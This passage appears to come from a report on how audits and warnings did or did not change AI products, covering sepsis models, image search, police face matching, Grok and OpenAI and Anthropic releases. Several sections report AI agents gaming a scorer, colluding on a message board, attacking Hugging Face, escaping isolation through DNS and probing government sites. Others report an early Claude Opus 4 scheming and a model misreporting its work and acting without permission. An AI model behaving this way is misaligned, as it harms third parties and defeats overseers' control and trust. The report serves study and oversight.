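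Google later said it had fixed the problem. Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, confirmed that a search for "CEO" now showed a reasonable share of women. They date the change to after the 2015 study and credit the attention it received. But they also cite a 2018 study in which the same search still returned mostly white men, so the timing is unclear. If the change came after the 2018 study, that study may deserve as much credit.

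Feng and Shah then added a country to the search. On Google, almost all the pictures for "CEO United States" showed men, as did all of those for "CEO UK". Even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" gave noticeably different results. For a fuller test, they searched for ten occupations from the 2015 study, each with and without "United States", and collected more than 18,000 images from Google and three foreign search engines. They scored each set of results by its distance from the employment statistics, with zero meaning a perfect match. With "United States" added, Google's scores ranged from 0.04 for engineers to 0.189 for software developers, with chief executives at 0.172.

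The researchers concluded that search engines had patched individual queries in an ad hoc way, which Shah called a "whack-a-mole" approach in a University of Washington article. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody outside Google could see what the company had changed, and Kay and colleagues had not searched for "CEO United States", so it isn't known whether those results had improved, worsened or stayed the same. Adding "United States" also changed the gender ratio on Baidu, Naver and Yandex, which the 2015 study had not tested. Longer queries may draw on different pictures whether or not a search engine had patched the shorter one. The results do establish that the fairer pictures for "CEO" did not carry over to "CEO United States".

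A wider repair seems to have been technically possible. Feng and Shah wrote a short program that goes down the list of results, moving up the next picture of whichever gender is under-represented so far. On their saved Google images, it cut the score for "CEO United States" from 0.172 to 0.021. It worked less well for nurses and primary-school teachers. It also needs gender labels for the pictures and reliable statistics for the occupation, which Google would not have for every search.

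### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients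 who developed sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 septic patients whom doctors had not already treated promptly.

Tech Brew (2021) misreported this result, saying that the model was correct only 63% of the time, which is not what an AUC of 0.63 means. Only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert went on to have sepsis during their stay, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* that an alert had a likelihood ratio of 1.94, meaning that it did not quite double the odds of sepsis.

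Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that his team and Epic disagreed about what to count as sepsis and when it began. Epic had therefore not necessarily miscalculated. It had relied on billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by detecting cases that doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in official quality measures and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

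Later tests mostly supported the Michigan result, but they also revealed large differences between hospitals.

| Where and when | Hospital stays or visits | Original model's AUC | Revised model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures, three sites for each model | Not given | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 38,455 | 0.63 | – |
| Nine hospitals, 2020–2022 | More than 800,000 | 0.54–0.72 | – |
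| Michigan, published in 2024 | 77,582 | 0.62 | – |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

Patel and colleagues pooled the three studies of the original model that met their criteria and got an average AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other published results range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not tell from the Michigan study alone how badly the model did on its own patients.

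In October 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the release of version 2 to November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan study appeared. Epic replaced the underlying method, adopted a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. These changes closely match the published criticisms, which probably influenced them, although Epic may also have had its own plans.

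Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the main test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients at four health systems, and the new one did better at every site. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new one had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. False alarms were still very common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The test excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan because those patients became septic within an hour and before a standard blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on the model's scores until then. The researchers also warn that the new alerts may have prompted doctors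 to order the tests and antibiotics that define a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

Hospitals have been slower to change than Epic. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. That was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after version 2 came out. The University of Michigan itself switched its alerts from the original model to version 2 only around November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their results.

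Keeping the old model is sometimes defensible. At one of the four health systems, it had an AUC of 0.84, as good as Epic had claimed, and a hospital needs time and staff to train and check a replacement. But a hospital can know that the model performs this well on its own patients only if it has tested it on them, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

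### Narrow fixes and changes in use

Changes to a product tended to come sooner than changes in where or how people used it. IBM took 66 days to improve its gender labels but more than two years to leave the market. Facebook removed some targeting categories soon after the first ProPublica test, but agreed to change how it delivered ads only in a settlement almost six years later. Image search fits the pattern less well because Google fixed the famous query, but nobody was asking it to withdraw the product.

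The difference is probably due in part to who has to act. IBM could release a new version without asking anyone, and the more accurate version was also easier to sell. Leaving the police market meant giving up customers. Epic could rewrite its model, but each hospital then had to decide whether to install it. The technology companies also made their larger changes after outside pressure, from protests in one case and a government lawsuit in the other, so those changes cannot be attributed to the test results alone.

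Repeating the original test exactly is the best way to find out whether a product has changed at all, but Google would have passed an exact repeat on "CEO", and Microsoft very nearly passed one on gender labels. Small variations can then show how far the repair extends. To do this, Feng and Shah only had to add a country to a search, and Imana and colleagues only had to label the same ad as a job instead of housing.

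## Cases in which release or use went ahead despite warnings

A retest can show that a flaw is still there, but not why the people in charge tolerated it. To learn why, outsiders need emails, minutes or a company's own account of its decision, and these usually become public only after something has gone wrong. Enough of this evidence is public to trace the decisions in four cases: a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, OpenAI agents that attacked another company, a biased face search used by British police, and Grok's sexualised images of real people. Except in the Grok case, the most specific warnings were internal.

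### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear, even when that is false or bad for them. Researchers had been publishing on the problem for years before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that all five assistants they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4, were sycophantic. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training a model on users' approval may teach it to flatter. OpenAI could learn from these findings what to look for, but they were not about the April 2025 update, which outside researchers could not test before its release.

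The internal warnings about a new version of GPT-4o were vague. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Before each launch, experienced employees spend a lot of time talking to the new version, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this version "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

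OpenAI's automated tests gave generally good results, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, mainly tracked progress and did not block launches.

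OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI said it launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it.

The good A/B test result did little to show whether the testers were right. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured whether users liked a model trained partly on user ratings, and a sycophantic model would probably do well on such a test.

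OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Reversing the decision was easier than in the other cases because the old version still existed and OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement.

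OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and block launches over behaviour problems even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. This account is unusually frank, but it comes from the company itself. OpenAI did not disclose how many testers had doubts or how strongly they objected, so it is unclear how serious the warning was.

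### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer.

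METR had published a relevant warning earlier in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

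The warning addressed the relevant area of risk, but no manager at OpenAI could have read it as a reason to stop a particular test. It covered four companies together, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. Each company could also redact its own non-public information or leave the project without public notice. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

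Two OpenAI employees apparently gave a more specific warning. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints part of a *New York Times* story, describes emails they sent to top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

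The newspaper had seen the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees raised the issue, but it is less clear whether they had these particular tests in mind. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but needs to improve faster.

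OpenAI also had warnings from its own systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who dealt with the July outage were still unaware of the board |
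| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | A shared software service failed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed the tests |
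| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to the agents' activity and then to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

Responders had already connected the June alert to the message board, but a week later the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know that the board existed or why it was important. This looks like a failure to pass information upwards. The emails describe a different failure, in which executives had heard the concern and put the schedule first. If both accounts are true, better reporting lines would have solved only part of the problem.

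METR's investigation cannot settle who was responsible. Its scope excluded OpenAI's earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and the company's planned remedies, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Three investigators spent six days at the company's offices. They could not query the main model involved, as Charnock and colleagues note, and had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the analysis.

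OpenAI says the safeguards were weak because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to switch off filters that make a model refuse, but a much weaker reason to leave out monitoring, because reading an agent's written reasoning afterwards does not lower its score. OpenAI already used software to do this for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not for these tests. The two employees had made a similar complaint.

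OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Even so, an older, less accurate monitor would have been better than none.

The tests stopped only after the agents had harmed another company. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected.

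OpenAI then required monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

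Later reporting revealed more internal complaints, but not all of them were about agents. In a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people describe concerns that staff raised with OpenAI's leaders and board, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The concerns were mainly about how easily a spy could obtain the company's secrets. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores.

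Some of the employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security, which fits the executives' reply in the emails. The complaints are therefore some evidence about the company's priorities, but not evidence that more people foresaw the July attack.

### Police face searches in Britain

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. Forces and other agencies run around 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The software scores each possible match and returns those above a threshold, so a higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more right ones.

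Warnings about this system went back several years. The Home office, the interior ministry, upgraded the algorithm in 2021 and tested it in 2022. The upgraded version found seven times as many correct matches as before, but it also produced more false matches for women than for men, and its results differed between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and *The Guardian*.

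The ministry then commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the test that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. This warning stayed internal for about fifteen months, until the results were published in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, first heard of the bias about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

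Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports a false positive identification rate of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. This is the share of searches that return a wrong person when the right one is not in the database. At those rates, 10,000 such searches for each group would produce 550 false matches for Black people and 4 for white people. The size of the gap depends on the match threshold. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports statistically significant differences by sex, skin colour and age at a threshold of 0.8.

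The National Police Chiefs' Council at first acted on the finding by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The following month it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". According to council documents reported by Wilding and Boffey, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14% after the change. The documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

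Those two percentages come only from the journalists' account of the council's documents. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the official account of the test, omits both figures, the higher threshold and its reversal. It describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

If the figures are right, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches producing a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500 out of 25,000 a month, a real loss to the police. But the figures include wrong matches as well as correct ones, so many of the 10,500 lost leads may have pointed to innocent people. To judge the trade-off, the police needed to know how many correct identifications they would lose. They could also have tried a threshold between the two.

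Officials defend the searches by saying that the software only suggests matches. A trained user and an investigating officer must both check them, and police must look for other evidence before acting. Up to November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. This is only mildly reassuring because nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told the journalists that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

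In December 2025 the biased system was still in use. The Home Office had bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups, and planned to try it in police work in early 2026. It presents the purchase as its response to the test, which is plausible because the testing was partly meant to inform future investment. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. None of these steps required forces to give up leads in the meantime.

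Of these cases, this one shows the motive most clearly. The police knew about the flaw and tried a setting that reduced it, but abandoned that setting because of its drawbacks for them. More evidence of bias would probably not have changed the decision, although earlier publication might have, by giving the regulator and the public a chance to object.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Unlike the other cases, this one began with specific, published warnings about the product itself. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that X users were getting Grok to undress women in photographs, usually down to underwear or a bikini. In August a reporter at *The Verge* tried the "spicy" setting of xAI's new video tool. It produced topless videos of Taylor Swift, although the reporter had not asked for nudity. A coalition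 led by the Consumer Federation of America then asked US federal and state authorities to investigate.

xAI kept the image tools available. Its own rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so the dispute was about enforcement. At the end of December, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress women, and in some cases children, in pictures that other people had posted. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, and he accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

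On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers. Over the next two days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for all users, including paying subscribers.

The timing suggests that government pressure was the deciding factor, though public anger and the threat to X's business were growing in the same two weeks. The reporters had shown the basic fault months earlier, but the number of victims and the prospect of fines and bans were new in January.

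### Selection and hindsight

Most of these cases are well documented because something went wrong, which led journalists and investigators to search for earlier warnings. In a large organisation, they will usually find some. They rarely look back in the same way at an update that testers disliked but users were happy with.

Studying only the failures can be misleading. Suppose a company launches 200 updates, and its testers express doubts about 40 of them. Four updates go badly wrong, including three that the testers had doubted. Someone who studies only those four will find that the company overrode its testers in three of them, and may conclude that it habitually ignores good advice, even though the other 37 updates the testers doubted did not go badly wrong.

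The doubts in this example are still useful, since 7.5% of the doubted updates failed, compared with 0.6% of the others. Whether the company should have held back all 40 doubted updates to prevent three failures depends on how much harm the failures did and how much the delays would have done. The four case histories don't include that information or the 37 false alarms. Any update that the company cancelled because of a tester's doubts would also be missing, since it never had the chance to fail.

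Hindsight makes the remaining warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more foreseeable than the others did. Anyone who now reads that testers thought GPT-4o "felt" slightly off already knows what was wrong with it, but the testers did not know, and the same words could have described many harmless changes in style.

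OpenAI published two accounts of the July incident on the same day. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have". To choose between the two, an outsider would need to know how many alerts like the one on 27 June the on-call staff received that summer, and how many were harmless. Letting the test continue may have been an ordinary judgement that turned out badly if there were hundreds of such alerts, but it was a serious mistake if there were only three.

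People can also remember a warning differently once they know the outcome. An employee whom managers overruled may remember the warning as more specific than it was, and the managers may remember it as vaguer. Messages written at the time are therefore better evidence than interviews, so it matters that *The New York Times* saw the employees' emails.

Hindsight is less likely to distort judgments of the police case than of the others, because the police chiefs had measurements of both the bias and the lost leads when they made their decision, and critics can judge it without relying on a later disaster. The decision became public only because journalists obtained internal documents, so other public bodies may have made the same choice, or the opposite one, without outsiders knowing.

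## Cases in which a finding changed a release

Test results have also led developers to retrain, restrict or hold back models. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, and nearly all began with private tests of unreleased models.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against deploying an early version of the model "either internally or externally". Apollo had tested that version for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against the wishes of its developer or user. Apollo gave the model a strongly worded goal and put it in situations where deception would help, and it deceived more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write a self-spreading computer worm, forged legal documents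 or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice.

Anthropic did not release the early version that Apollo tested. Anthropic's testers had also noticed that early versions obeyed harmful system prompts too readily, and the company found that it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. After further training, Anthropic tried similar scenarios on the final model and judged it much less likely to comply. The system card contained no Apollo results for the final version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own assessment of the fix.

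The case is good evidence that a developer will fix a model before release, but weaker evidence that an outsider can stop a launch. Anthropic already knew of a closely related fault and was still training the model, so it would probably have fixed the problem anyway. Nobody knows what it would have done if Apollo had objected to the finished model a week before launch.

### Biological thresholds in 2025

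Anthropic launched Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which were stronger than those it had used for any earlier model. Its safety framework required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic applied the protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not determined that it had.

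The company added safeguards that most customers would hardly have noticed: software that checks conversations as they happen and blocks a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights.

Two months later, OpenAI took a similar step when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had already set out its plans for stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the threshold.

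Both companies acted on inconclusive results. When OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o a few months earlier, managers had no rule for handling them. The biological thresholds came with a rule, set in advance, that doubt was a reason for caution. The companies could also do what the thresholds required and still sell both models, which they did.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In one test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, whereas Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software,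 so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic stated in the system card that its safety framework had not required it to restrict the model. A company can therefore restrict a model even when no threshold requires it, if the danger is plain enough. Anthropic could still benefit commercially from the restricted release, because the partners were potential paying customers and the model's ability to find flaws in every major operating system was good publicity.

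Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Fortune (2026) connects the request to concern in Washington about the cyber abilities of Mythos and of an OpenAI model. What officials had learned about one company's model thus seems to have affected another company's release.

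The limits did not last long. Axios reported the request on 25 June, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives 9 July as the date for the wider release.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted work on its models several times between July and October 2026, for different reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
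| By 20 July | Staff saw new kinds of failure while using a long-running model | Internal use of that model | Limited access resumed with new tests and monitoring |
| Late July, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models | Most training resumed, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| 7 August | Cyber tests of Astra, an unreleased model | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI cleared Astra for release on 1 September, with limits |
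| 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI fixed the gap and resumed |
| 28 September | Poor alignment results for GPT-6.1 Astra | That model's release, planned for October | OpenAI turned to later models |

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. It covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, on the latest models intended for deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the July attack and the early evidence about Astra. The attack was almost certainly the earlier reason, because *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the pause to late July, and OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra only on the night of 6 August.

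OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because, after a few days of tests and expert assessment, it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced the finding the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

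*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests led OpenAI to conclude that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

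A Critical cyber rating delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and changed its conditions, but did not prevent it. OpenAI took 25 days from the first warning to decide that the safeguards were good enough. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added filters and monitoring for those that got through. When it announced the release, it said that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first. EconoTimes reported the rating when Astra was already on the market, on the same day that it published *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

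The September pause came after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access consulted a public chatbot. While working on an information-search task, the agent found that it could send queries through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI had announced tighter isolation only a month before. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The agent kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

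After agents probed US government sites, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools for 11 days. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

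Anthropic also paused work, on a smaller scale. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by 1 September it had paused parts of its work after cyber incidents and had resumed most of that work under new safeguards.

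### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results stopping a release. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing long tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users than they were about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

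News reports differ on how final the decision was. Zeff writes that OpenAI was scrapping the release to concentrate on future models, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls it a delay. Either way, OpenAI did not release the model to customers in October as planned. The decision fits OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o launch, to block releases over a model's behaviour, though this time the staff who objected could also cite poor test scores.

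The timing probably helped. OpenAI's training was still paused, government agencies had just learned that the company's agents had misused their websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day. A launch that week would have been awkward even for a model with mediocre results. The summer's incidents had also shown what pushing ahead without permission could lead to, and may have persuaded managers to take that sort of fault seriously when the tests found it in the model.

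The two kinds of evidence are hard to separate completely. The September escape happened during a test designed to measure something else. OpenAI also turned the July attack into a test by giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. That result became part of the case for releasing Astra.

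Of the three largest interruptions, incidents caused the two general pauses in training, and tests caused the restrictions on Astra. This division makes sense because a company can respond to a test result by holding back only the model tested, but an escape exposes a weakness in the systems that every model runs on.

Researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted outsiders to be able to examine it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the public information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm,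 so OpenAI could have been very cautious or only just cautious enough.

### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

During research, models train in isolated environments without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of these environments. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can also halt a job centrally, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. These measures closely match what went wrong in September.

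Before employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether its monitors would detect unintended behavior. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. This review is useful because fixed tests had missed failures that appeared only when staff used a model for long tasks. Outside parties also test OpenAI's most capable models and the protections against misuse.

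OpenAI still judges its own evidence. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends safeguards, but the Preparedness Framework allows top leadership to reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The company also wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that standard an "aspirational north star".

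### Models that stay inside the company

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that better reviews will be enough. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some considered the problem fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees worried that models were learning to game their rewards and hide their real reasoning from monitors. Several feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

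OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", citing a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

The account is good evidence of a real dispute, but much weaker evidence of how many employees hold each view or whether the worried ones are right. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small part of the workforce at two large companies, and people with serious worries are more likely to talk to a reporter.

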